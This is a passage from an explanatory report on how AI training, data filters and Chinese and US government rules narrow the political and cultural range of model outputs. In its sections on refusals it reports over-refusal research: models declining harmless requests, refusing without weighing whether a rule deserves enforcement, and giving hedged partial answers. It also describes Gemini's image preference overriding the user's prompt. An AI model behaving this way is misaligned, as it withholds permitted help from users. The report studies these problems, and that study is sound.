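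Rozado (2024), in *The political preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chat models. Most tests placed most models left of centre, although the Nolan Test classed most of them as centrist. GPT-4 gave no valid answer about a third of the time, mainly because it said it had no political preferences. Rozado's program then asked again, up to ten times. The results therefore show which way a model leans when pressed to choose, and a user who asks once may get a refusal instead.

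Rozado moved models to different political positions with modest amounts of supervised fine-tuning data, which shows that developers can choose a model's political direction. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the study as evidence that political preferences form during fine-tuning, because the base models scored closer to neutral. But Rozado called the base-model results inconclusive. Those models gave invalid answers 42 per cent of the time, and the program's classifications of their answers matched Rozado's only 56 per cent of the time.

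A later paper, *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025), used language models to classify documents from the training datasets behind Olmo 3 and two other models by political leaning. The base-training datasets had between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The ratio was 6.28 in Olmo 3's SFT data and 4.46 in its DPO data, although a smaller share of those datasets was political. The classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger.

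The researchers then tested the models on 239 statements from European voting-advice sites, covering eight policy areas. The Olmo 3 base model leaned the same way as its tuned versions, but more weakly. Fortier and colleagues found a similar pattern with metaphors, where tuning strengthened the base model's existing preferences. A model's positions also correlated closely with those in its training data, at 0.91 or above for every version of Olmo 3. This is good evidence of an association but not of a cause, because the test covered only eight policy areas and no experiment changed the data.

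### A newspaper's test of six chatbots

In 2026 the Washington Post put political questions to six chatbots and recorded whether each answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports these results:

| Model | Answers with only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
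| Gab Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gemini gave both sides in the other 93 per cent of its answers. Arya's score is surprising because Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built the model with conservative principles. A developer's stated values may therefore have little effect on its model's default answers. DeepSeek's score provides little evidence about the positions that Chinese rules require, which audits of Chinese models test with different questions.

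A critic repeated the test for two of the models in *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, published on the forum LessWrong. The Post had told the models to write no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level, and not to give "the essay" a title. The critic removed these instructions and dropped the questions that did not reflect a real party divide, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources. On each remaining question, at least 30 per cent of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30 per cent of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one.

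| Share of answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80% | 43% |
| Repeat without the word limit | 62% | 17% |
| Repeat without any of the instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Same, without fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

The original test limited answers to 30 words, which left little room for a second view, so it partly measured what models leave out when they have to be brief. The results are still useful because some users ask for short answers, but they are weak evidence about the replies most people get.

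An answer can mention both sides and still favour one. The critic had language models judge the overall leaning of the answers in the last row. They rated 67 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers as at least somewhat left of centre, but only 11 per cent as solidly left. They found no partisan preference in 81 per cent of Claude's. The critic checked only samples of these judgements by hand, and what counts as "centre" depends on the country and the year. Still, the results suggest that GPT-5.5 has a moderate default leaning that counting one-sided answers does not measure well.

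Developers also run their own tests for political bias. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says the company trains Claude to treat opposing views with equal depth and quality. According to eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness on Anthropic's test, the two Claude models 94 and 95, GPT-5 89 and Llama 4 66. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* reports little bias on neutral prompts and moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. It also estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show political bias, but most ChatGPT responses are presumably not about politics, so the figure is of little use for judging the ones that are.

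Even-handedness is also a value that training can instil, and a model can satisfy it with nearly the same balanced overview every time.

### Whose country's opinions?

Tuned models also reflect some cultures more closely than others. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* evaluated five GPT models and found that their values most resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that models matched public opinion well in only a few countries.

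That study also found that the language of the prompt can move a model toward a particular country's opinions. But *Clash of Languages* (2026) compared prompts in 16 languages on 14 political topics and found that the differences between two languages could shrink or reverse from one topic to the next, so a user who switches to Chinese can't expect a consistent shift toward one political side.

Instruction tuning doesn't move every model the same way. *Whose Norms?* (2026) tested how models weigh personal preferences against cultural norms. Tuning moved Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, toward personal preferences, but moved DeepSeek and Mistral toward cultural norms.

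Training on answers from many countries, an obvious remedy, made models' answers differ less between countries in one study. In *Aligned but Flattened*, Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026) trained six assistant models on answers from 14 countries to the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll. They asked each model to answer as people of different nationalities, ages and social classes, and measured how much the answers differed between countries. Real respondents scored 37.9. The models scored 17.5 to 31.2 before the training and 0.5 to 10.6 after it.

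Yet every model's answers had moved closer to those of the people it was imitating, largely because the models gave the most popular answer more often than people do. People chose an average of 3.61 different options per question, while the trained models used little more than one. The option a model favoured was not always the most popular one among real people. When asked how often they attended religious services, the simulated people of one Qwen model mostly chose an option that only 6 per cent of real respondents had picked.

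The diversity score compares the answers that models gave, so it can't show whether the rarer opinions disappeared or just became too unlikely to appear. Either way, models required to match a nation's values could match them better on average while leaving out most of the disagreement within that nation.

### More variety in the wrong place

A value requirement can also increase variety. In 2024, Google's Gemini produced images of Black people as Nazis, which the LessWrong post describes as a botched attempt at racial inclusivity. Showing people of different races corrects a narrow default when the prompt is "a doctor" or "a family", since nothing in the prompt calls for one race. But when a user asks for German soldiers in 1943, the historical context limits who should appear.

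A score for the variety of people in the images would have gone up in both cases. In Dhingra's terms, the first request is about fair representation and the second is partly about facts, but Gemini applied the same preference to both.

The episode resembles steerability loss because a trained or built-in preference overrode information in the prompt. But the pictures alone do not show whether the failure came from a change in the model's weights or from a hidden instruction added to each prompt, which would be much easier to remove.

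### The case for a narrow default

Many prompts give no clue about the user's values, and the model has to answer anyway. A narrow default makes that answer predictable, so developers can test it and users can learn what to expect. It also makes harmful answers rarer.

Varying the default also has drawbacks. If an assistant picked one of ten rent policies at random for each voter, its answers would be diverse overall, but each voter would get a one-sided recommendation chosen by chance. Dierking and colleagues accept that a narrow default can be a useful fallback, as long as the assistant drops it once the user's needs are clear. They also argue that views should appear in suitable proportions across many different prompts, rather than change each time someone repeats a question. Their proposed method, stance-distribution matching, aims to achieve this.

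Their experiments suggest that this kind of default is feasible. DPO with a strong penalty established the default but left the model mostly steerable, and recognition training restored steerability without removing much of the default. Some evidence from commercial models is also encouraging. Harrison (2025) describes a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors in which users saw a left-leaning slant in several popular models. A small change to the prompt made many of the models more neutral, and more users trusted the result. But moving to a neutral answer is probably easier than arguing faithfully for an unfamiliar position, so the study tests only part of steerability.

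Being able to override a default also helps some users more than others. A tenant can ask for the best case for rent caps, but someone who has never heard of a land tax will not ask for the case for one, and the default answer can leave it out without sounding partisan. Ceron and colleagues cite an estimate that about 13 per cent of eligible UK voters may have used conversational AI to inform their vote. Many of them presumably asked because they did not yet know the options, so the default answer matters more for them than whether the model can give a different one on request.

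## What content filters remove from training data and from answers

Training toward preferred values makes some answers less likely, while content filters can remove them altogether. A filter can exclude the text a model would have learned those answers from, or block the answers before they reach the user.

### How a filter changes the mix of text

Developers use three main kinds of filter on training data. A blocklist removes every page or sentence that contains a listed word. A toxicity classifier learns from examples people have labelled as abusive or harmless, and removes text that scores above a threshold. A quality classifier removes text that differs too much from a sample the developers consider good, such as Wikipedia. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that recent ones give less detail about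 filtering than earlier ones. Most of the evidence therefore comes from public datasets and filters researchers have rebuilt.

Every filter misses some bad text and removes some harmless text. The share of harmless text that it removes is its false-positive rate. If that rate is higher for one group's writing than for another's, the filter changes the mix even when both groups write the same proportion of abuse. The rates in this example are invented:

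| | Dialect A | Dialect B |
|---|---|---|
| Pages before filtering | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Toxic pages (5% of each) | 45,000 | 5,000 |
| Toxic pages removed (90% of each) | 40,500 | 4,500 |
| Harmless pages removed | 17,100 (2%) | 19,000 (20%) |
| Pages left | 842,400 | 76,500 |

Filtering reduces dialect B's share of the pages from 10 to 8.3 per cent. Of the dialect B pages removed, 81 per cent were harmless, compared with 30 per cent for dialect A. Four such filters in a row would reduce dialect B's share to 4.7 per cent if their errors were independent. Real filters often flag the same pages, so the effect of stacking them is probably smaller.

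The single filter would barely change a diversity score. The effective number of dialects falls from 1.38 to 1.33, because dialect B was already rare. Counts of removed pages and diversity scores therefore measure different things, and most studies of filters report only the counts.

### The C4 blocklist

The best-known example of filtered training data is C4, a large collection of English web pages. Its makers removed every page containing a word from a list originally compiled to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared C4 with a version made without this filter. They grouped 100,000 of the excluded pages by subject and found that only 31 per cent belonged to largely sexual groups. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics.

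They also used a program to estimate each page's dialect:

| Most likely dialect | Share of pages the blocklist removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
| Other | 7.2% |

Among identity terms, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to appear on removed pages. The researchers read 50 excluded pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", and found that 22 per cent of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36 per cent of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Some discussed same-sex marriage. The blocklist therefore removed legitimate material on a subject where it is needed, but most of the pages in this small sample were the kind it was meant to remove.

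The dialect figures are less certain than they look. For *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues asked three native speakers to check pages that the same program had labelled as African American English. Even among the pages labelled with the highest confidence, the speakers recognised features of the dialect in only 23 per cent. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or musicians' names.

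The blocklist also explains only part of the dialect's scarcity. Deas and colleagues found that African American English made up 0.11 per cent of pages without the blocklist and 0.07 per cent with it. Other factors, perhaps the choice of sources or the other cleaning steps, did more to make it rare.

### Why classifiers mistake a dialect for abuse

Classifiers can make the same kind of error as a word list because of the labels they learn from. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, give two reasons. Raters who do not know African American English often misjudge it as toxic. People also direct a lot of abuse at minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear often in the toxic examples, and a classifier learns to treat the words themselves as a sign of toxicity.

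Xu and colleagues tested several methods of making GPT-2, an early language model, less toxic. All the methods relied on labelled examples of toxic and harmless comments. The team then measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. One method raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in mainstream English, but by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. The team could vary the strength of another method. Perplexity on African American English was about three times as high as on mainstream English before treatment, and almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting.

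Crowdworkers also found that the treated models tended to change the subject when a prompt was in African American English. The study did not measure diversity, but a model that is less able to continue a conversation in a dialect produces a narrower range of text.

### What counts as good writing

Quality classifiers look more neutral because they aren't trained to detect abuse. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the classifier OpenAI used for GPT-3, training it to distinguish Wikipedia, books and popular web articles from random web pages. They then used it to score 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools.

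Topic had the largest effect on the score. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than pieces about food, and pieces about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9.

Schools in wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas also scored slightly higher. A doubling of local house prices was associated with a score only 1 point higher, and all the school and neighbourhood factors together explained about 14 per cent of the differences between schools. The filter seems to narrow the range of subjects and styles directly, and the range of authors mostly as a result.

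The scores did not track reliability, which weakens the case for accepting a narrower range of texts to get better information. Articles from factually reliable and unreliable news sites scored about the same. Among books, Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored lower than fan fiction. Gururangan and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered text, so they found which texts the filter scores highly but did not measure how much filtering would change a model's output.

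### Fewer women in generated images

To test the effects of filtering, OpenAI trained two versions of an image generator that came before DALL·E 2, one on all the data and the other on data without violent and sexual images. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) reported that for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model showed more men than women, while the filtered model showed almost only men.

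The filters reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the image captions by 14 per cent and of the word "man" by 6 per cent. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers might also be biased. The gap in the captions is small compared with the change in the generated pictures. The model may have exaggerated the gap, as generative models tend to do with dominant patterns, or the filter may have affected pictures of businesswomen more than pictures of women in general, but these explanations can't be distinguished from the captions alone.

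OpenAI then gave more weight in training to the kinds of image that the filter had made rarer. A classifier estimated whether each remaining image was more typical of the unfiltered or the filtered data. If the odds were 4 to 1 for the unfiltered data, the image counted four times. With these weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were within about 1 per cent of their original values, and the model's pictures were much closer to the unfiltered model's. Weighting cannot bring back a kind of image that the filter removed completely.

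The filters removed about 5 per cent of the data, most of it harmless. OpenAI had set them to catch nearly everything bad, even if that meant many false positives, reasoning that it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the next version combined looser general filters with stricter ones for specific categories, such as graphic sexual images. The company says this change enlarged the dataset and reduced the model's bias against generating women.

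### Current training data

More recent audits found the same unevenness in text, though different types of filter remove different groups more often. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran seven filters on English web pages and counted how many mentions of real people each one removed. They use "post-colonial" for people from former colonies and from minorities such as African Americans.

| Share of mentions removed | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
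|---|---|---|---|---|
| The C4 blocklist | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| A list of slurs | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| A toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| A quality classifier based on Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| A quality classifier based on popular links | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The filters meant to reduce harm removed more mentions of women, but they removed little overall. Part of this gap comes from removing pornography, as intended, because pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions these filters removed. The quality classifiers removed far more text and affected men most. They were also poor at removing abuse, and the Wikipedia-based classifier kept about nine in ten of the sentences that other filters had flagged as harmful.

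Deas and colleagues tested 16 language, toxicity and quality classifiers and found that 13 gave lower scores to African American English than to mainstream English. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an example of good text. Across 12 public collections, the dialect's share of the text ranged from 0.0009 per cent in one that keeps only educational pages to 0.18 per cent in one with little filtering. The collections also draw on different sources, so the difference can't be attributed to filtering alone.

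Removing such text can also distort what is left. About half of the C4 pages in which the native speakers recognised the dialect seemed unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some were marketing posts by companies imitating the dialect.

Another audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), examined sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. Among these, the C4 blocklist flagged 77 per cent of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49 per cent of those that mentioned cisgender people. A list of slurs, by contrast, flagged 3.5 and 5.7 per cent respectively. These figures don't measure how often a filter flags such sentences on the web as a whole, where most sentences trigger no filter.

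*FineVision* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that filtering image-text data to keep only English captions weakens a model's cultural understanding and its performance for poorer groups. The same filtering raises scores on Western-centred tests, so a developer who relies on them would see an improvement.

### From removed pages to narrower output

None of these text audits trained a model on the filtered data, and removing pages does not necessarily make a collection less varied. *ReScraper* (2026) describes a cleaning method that deletes about twice as many pages as two rival methods. When the researchers cut all the cleaned collections to the same length, theirs had the highest share of distinct three-word and five-word sequences. Much web text consists of repeated menus and notices, and removing them makes the rest more varied. This is one of the few direct measurements of diversity after filtering,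 but it covers only wording, so a collection could score well even after losing every page in a minority dialect.

Filtering can also improve models when the training budget is limited. In *TBDFiltering* (2026), models trained on filtered text did better on eight common tasks than models trained on a random sample of the same size.

The advantage of filtering training data may disappear when models are trained with more computing power. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models of several sizes on a sample of web text and on five filtered versions of it, the strictest of which kept only 2.1 per cent of the text. The unfiltered sample gave the worst results when computing power was low but the best when there was enough of it, even though the tests measured how well the models predicted cleaned and educational text, the kind that filters favour.

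The experiment used small samples. Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for the whole web collection, training without a filter would become the best choice only at about 10^30 arithmetic operations. They measured how well the models predicted text, not how varied their writing was. Still, their result weakens the usual argument that a developer must choose between a broad dataset and a capable model.

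Developers can sometimes repair a filtered dataset by adding the kind of material the filter removed. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* reports that quality-filtered web text left models weaker at code, and that mixing in 30 per cent selected code gave the best overall results. This works when developers know what is missing and have another source for it, which is easier for code than for a mostly spoken dialect.

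### What filters on answers do to the distribution

Developers can train a model to refuse, add classifiers that check prompts or replies, and have a program rewrite the prompt before the model sees it.

These methods have different effects on variety. Suppose again that a model gives ten equally likely answers about rents, and that a filter wrongly objects to three of them:

| What happens to the three answers | Users who get an answer | Effective number among those answers |
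|---|---|---|
| The system deletes them and samples again | 100% | 7.0 |
| One stock refusal replaces them | 70% | 7.0 |
| The system steers all three to one of the other seven | 100% | 5.7 |
| The system rewords each one but keeps its proposal | 100% | 10.0 |

Deleting and resampling answers keeps the proportions among those that remain. Steering to a single safe answer narrows the range most and is the hardest to notice, since every user receives a normal reply. Changing only the tone removes just the original wording.

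A filter can narrow the output even when every answer is harmless. One method that Xu and colleagues tested generates ten replies and returns the one with the lowest toxicity score, even if the scores differ only slightly, instead of removing only replies that score above a threshold. If the classifier always ranked the ten rent answers in the same order, this method would return the lowest-scoring answer 65 per cent of the time, and the effective number of answers would fall from 10 to 2.6.

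DALL·E 3 combines most of these methods. According to OpenAI's system card, ChatGPT may refuse a request, classifiers check the messages, and another classifier checks each image. When the image classifier detects sexual content that the user didn't ask for, the system can rerun the prompt and steer the new image away from what triggered the classifier.

ChatGPT also rewrites the prompts for DALL·E 3. It removes the names of public figures and describes branded objects in generic terms, which narrows the range of pictures. But it also adds varied details about people the user has not described, which widens the range. Without this step, DALL·E 3 tended to show people who looked white, female and young, and could produce very similar images for the same vague prompt.

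OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes an earlier version of the idea. After the company changed how the system handled prompts such as "firefighter", users were 12 times as likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds. But OpenAI found that rewriting a prompt could also change its meaning, add people to scenes that had none, or give human features to objects. In tests, a second rewriting model produced more varied prompts, but OpenAI launched without one to keep the system fast and simple.

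### Refusals of harmless requests

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 144 refusals in which GPT-4o gave no explanation and found that 72 per cent were identical. Two Llama 3.1 models also each had a fixed formula for refusing. Newer models vary their refusals more and tend to give reasons. These refusals are more informative, but they can inflate a diversity score.

Over-refusal means declining a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. The standard tests use prompts such as how to "kill" a computer program. Current models rarely fail them. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets and found the classic over-refusal sets "close to saturated".

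Over-refusal may persist outside these tests, which cover only plainly safe requests. *Blind Refusal* (2026) examines requests for help getting around a rule that is unjust, absurd, or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The classic tests leave these requests out because they involve breaking a rule. The paper describes models that decline without considering whether the rule deserves to be enforced. These refusals matter more for variety than refusals over a misunderstood verb, because the refused answers may include criticism of the rule itself.

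*Blind Refusal* also cites a correlation of 0.89 between the safety scores of 32 leading models and how often they refuse harmless requests. But the figure compares the models' rankings, so it could be just as high if every model rarely refused such requests. It also does not show that a developer must accept more of these refusals to make a model safer.

Refusal rates also depend on what researchers count as a refusal. *RefusalBench* (2026), a test with prompts from biological research, counts blocks by the provider's filter as refusals, while the study with the ten test sets records them separately. The two could therefore report different refusal rates for the same behaviour.

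Counting only whether a model answers or refuses also misses partial answers. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-step scale: a direct answer, partial help, a plain refusal, a refusal that cites policy, and a shutdown that also rejects safe requests on related subjects. Partial help includes hedged replies that leave out important details, which can narrow what a user learns without looking like a refusal.

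### Uneven filtering by language, topic and group

*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) measured refusals and omissions by asking 14 models about 2,371 political figures in up to six languages. Only 3.3 per cent of the 156,486 responses were refusals, but the rates varied by language. Claude and GPT-4o refused most often in Chinese, and Mistral in Arabic. A user's language can therefore determine whether a model answers. The study also covers Russian and Chinese models, whose refusals and omissions may be due to political rules.

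Gemini refused to answer far more often with its default safety filters on, particularly when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. This suggests that the filters caused the refusals, but the two sets of answers came from different versions of Gemini, which could also explain the difference.

To find omissions, the researchers looked for facts that at least 80 per cent of the models mentioned about a person. In English, most models linked 310 figures from one group of developed countries to a crime. For 9 per cent of these figures, GPT-4o did not mention a crime that the others did. Claude left out more than most models, but it also wrote shorter answers, and the study did not adjust for length. Omissions may result from shorter answers, so they are weaker evidence of filtering than refusals or error messages.

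Classifiers for prompts and replies show some of the same biases as filters for training data. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues tested three on the web sentences from their audit:

| Share of sentences flagged | About cisgender people | About transgender people | About men | About women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard (Meta) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
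| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

All three tend to block similar subjects, even though their developers work on different continents and define harm differently. If one of them blocks a user's subject, switching to a competitor may therefore not help.

Two students reviewed 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91 per cent of those that the three classifiers flagged. For 54 sentences, their reason was that removal would lose a political viewpoint. One of these sentences accused the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in voters, and all three classifiers flagged it. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so the 91 per cent is not a normal false-positive rate. They also tested single sentences from web pages, a form of input the classifiers would rarely receive in a real conversation.

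### How far better filters can help

Better classifiers can remove fewer harmless items while catching about as many harmful ones. While developing DALL·E 3, OpenAI cleaned the training labels of its classifier for sexual images and added examples in which only a small part of the picture was offensive. On one test set, the false-positive rate fell from 22.3 to 10.4 per cent, while the share of offensive images it caught fell only from 88.9 to 88.1 per cent. On a set of 64 difficult images, detection rose from 1.6 to 78.1 per cent.

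A filter with a lower average false-positive rate can still wrongly remove a larger share of one group's text than another's. If both false-positive rates in the invented example fell by half, to 1 and 10 per cent, dialect B's share would recover from 8.3 to 9.2 per cent, still short of the original 10. To close the rest of the gap, developers need to measure errors separately for each group, which for dialects requires raters who can read them.

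It also requires agreement about which removals are errors. Deas and colleagues found that the C4 blocklist reduced the share of African American English pages that native speakers considered inappropriate or stereotyped, although about a quarter of the remaining pages fell into each category. But the speakers agreed little about what was inappropriate, and no more than chance about what was a stereotype. Classifiers trained on different speakers' judgments would therefore have removed different pages.

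## Government rules on the values and positions that models express

Developers choose their own training targets and filters, but some governments also set requirements. China regulates the values in generated content for every service open to the public on the mainland, while the United States regulates ideology only in the models that federal agencies buy. Any narrowing of answers comes from the way developers turn legal phrases into filters, training data and tests, as neither government has stated uniform answers as an aim.

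### China's 2023 measures

China's main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which seven central government bodies issued in 2023. Article 4 requires anyone who provides or uses these services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values". It bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the nation's image, undermines national unity or spreads "fake and harmful information". It also requires measures against discrimination. Article 7 requires developers to increase the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data.

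The April 2023 draft was stricter than the final version. Zhang (2023) reported in *China's New AI Regulations* that the draft required generated content to "embody the Core Socialist Values". According to The Decoder, the final version dropped fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) and asks companies to take effective measures towards the goals rather than meet them in every case.

The Measures exempt companies and universities that build or use models without offering them to the public. Article 17 adds duties for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice include general chatbots. Their providers must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator, normally before launch. If a service later produces illegal content, Article 14 requires the provider to stop it, correct the model through further training and report to the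 authorities. This training changes the model's weights, so one illegal answer can lead to changes in lawful answers too.

### From a legal phrase to a test

China's twelve official core socialist values, which include freedom, equality and patriotism, are too general to program into a filter. TC260, the country's standards committee for cybersecurity, gave developers more specific requirements in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), also known as TC260-003. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China then issued a national standard on the same subject, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. Companies including Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek helped draft it.

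The standard turns the phrase into eight types of forbidden content, including separatism, terrorism, pornography and harm to the national image. The eighth is any other content that laws and regulations prohibit, so the list is open-ended. The standard does not test whether answers promote any of the twelve values. Another 23 types cover discrimination, commercial violations, violations of personal rights and, for sensitive uses such as medicine, inaccurate or useless answers.

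Developers apply these 31 types at almost every stage of building a model:

| Stage | What the 2025 standard sets out |
|---|---|
| Choosing sources | No source in which more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy" |
| Filtering | At least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, plus classifiers and manual checks |
| Training | Safety as one of the main measures of answer quality; fine-tuning on labelled safety examples as a suggested method |
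| Testing answers | At least 2,000 questions, updated monthly; at least 90% of sampled answers free of all 31 risks |
| Testing refusals | At least 500 questions the model should refuse and 500 it should not |
| Deployment | Checks on what users type, and suspension for repeated violations |

The 5 per cent limit applies to whole sources, such as a website or a dataset. If 6,000 of a forum's 100,000 posts contain forbidden content, a developer must leave out the other 94,000 as well. If only 4,000 posts broke the rules, the developer could keep the forum and filter those posts out. Sites about politics are more likely to cross the limit than sites about cooking, and excluding them would also remove their lawful arguments from the training data. The standard partly offsets this by requiring several sources for each language and type of data. Developers who use foreign data must combine it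 "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard sets no ratio.

The test bank can also become a training target, because the standard suggests using its questions to improve the model and then testing again. Another provision tells developers to bring answers closer to "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception". That should reduce mistakes on factual questions, but it would favour the majority's view on a question such as how to deal with rising rents.

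### Questions a model should not refuse

Under the standard, a model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously invite illegal content, and must answer all others. An assessor draws at least 300 questions from a bank of questions the model should refuse, and at least 300 from a bank of questions it should answer. The model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the first set and at most 5 per cent of the second. To have about a 99 per cent chance of passing either test, a model would need a true refusal rate of roughly 97 per cent on the questions it should refuse, or under 3 per cent on those it should answer.

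The second bank matters because a general chatbot could pass the main safety test by refusing all 2,000 questions in the main bank, since a refusal contains no separatism or pornography.

The permitted questions must cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a chatbot cannot pass by avoiding them. Its answers also must not harm the national image, so the safest way to meet both requirements is to give an acceptable account every time. A limit on refusals can therefore lead a chatbot to give slanted answers to questions it would otherwise have refused, and a researcher who counted only refusals would record an improvement. A later section covers audits of Chinese models, which show how often the models refuse and how often they give slanted answers.

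Models built for one field may have to refuse more questions. If a subject in the second question bank falls outside the model's field, the developer may leave out questions on it, but should then add questions on it to those the model should refuse. A medical chatbot could therefore have to decline ordinary questions about Chinese history.

Providers also have much control over the test, because they build the question banks. The second bank needs only twenty questions per subject, and a developer can choose easy ones. Under TC260-003, a company could do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. The company's legal representative and the people responsible for safety and legal review had to sign an in-house report, which gave them a personal reason to be cautious.

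### How binding the standard is

The 2025 standard uses nearly the same numbers as TC260-003 but gives some of them less weight. It moves the refusal limits from the main text to an appendix marked "for reference", along with the sizes of the question banks. The 5 per cent limit on sources and the 90 per cent pass rate remain in the main text. The 2025 standard also drops two older provisions, one barring developers from training on information that China blocks and one instructing them to guide models towards "positive" content.

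According to Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance website, the 2025 safety standard is officially a recommendation, unlike the mandatory standard on labelling AI-generated content that took effect two months earlier. But the safety standard is meant to support the filing process, so a company that needs to file has a strong reason to follow it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University that translated the safety standard, doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

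A companion standard covers training data in more detail. CSET translated a draft, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, but found no public copy of the final version, which China issued in April 2025, so outsiders cannot easily check what the final rules exclude.

In the same month, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, announced a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. Its first targets included services that had skipped the filing process. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes tougher enforcement this year to the labelling rules and new rules for particular sectors. Neither development suggests that regulators have started to punish unnecessary refusals.

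### Officially curated training data

The Chinese government also helps supply training data. On 15 September 2026 the Cyber Security Association of China released the 120-gigabyte version 4.0 of the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus. The technology site IT之家 reported in *中文互联网基础语料 4.0 发布* (2026) that the association worked under the internet regulator's guidance, with contributions from Baidu, the speech technology company iFlytek and the question-and-answer site Zhihu, among others. Developers can get the data after registering and verifying their identity.

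A People's Daily article, which the portal 网易 (NetEase) carried as *中文互联网基础语料4．0等三类高质量数据集正式发布* (2026), describes the data in the Chinese Internet Basic Corpus 4.0 as high-quality and trustworthy after strict processing. It mentions no ideological criterion, but the organisations that built the corpus have to follow the government's content rules, so the corpus probably contains little that those rules forbid.

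If the corpus is all plain Chinese text, it has about 40 billion characters, while leading models learn from trillions of tokens. It is too small on its own to determine the range of a model's output. It could have more influence if many developers repeat it in their training mix because it is easy to defend in an assessment. Their models would then share more training material.

### The American order and the contract clause

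President Trump's July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy, both quoted in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy and scientific inquiry, and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires them to be nonpartisan and not to favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgements into outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

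In Dierking and colleagues' terms, the order restricts a model's default viewpoint but permits steerability, so an official who asks for the progressive case for rent caps can still get it.

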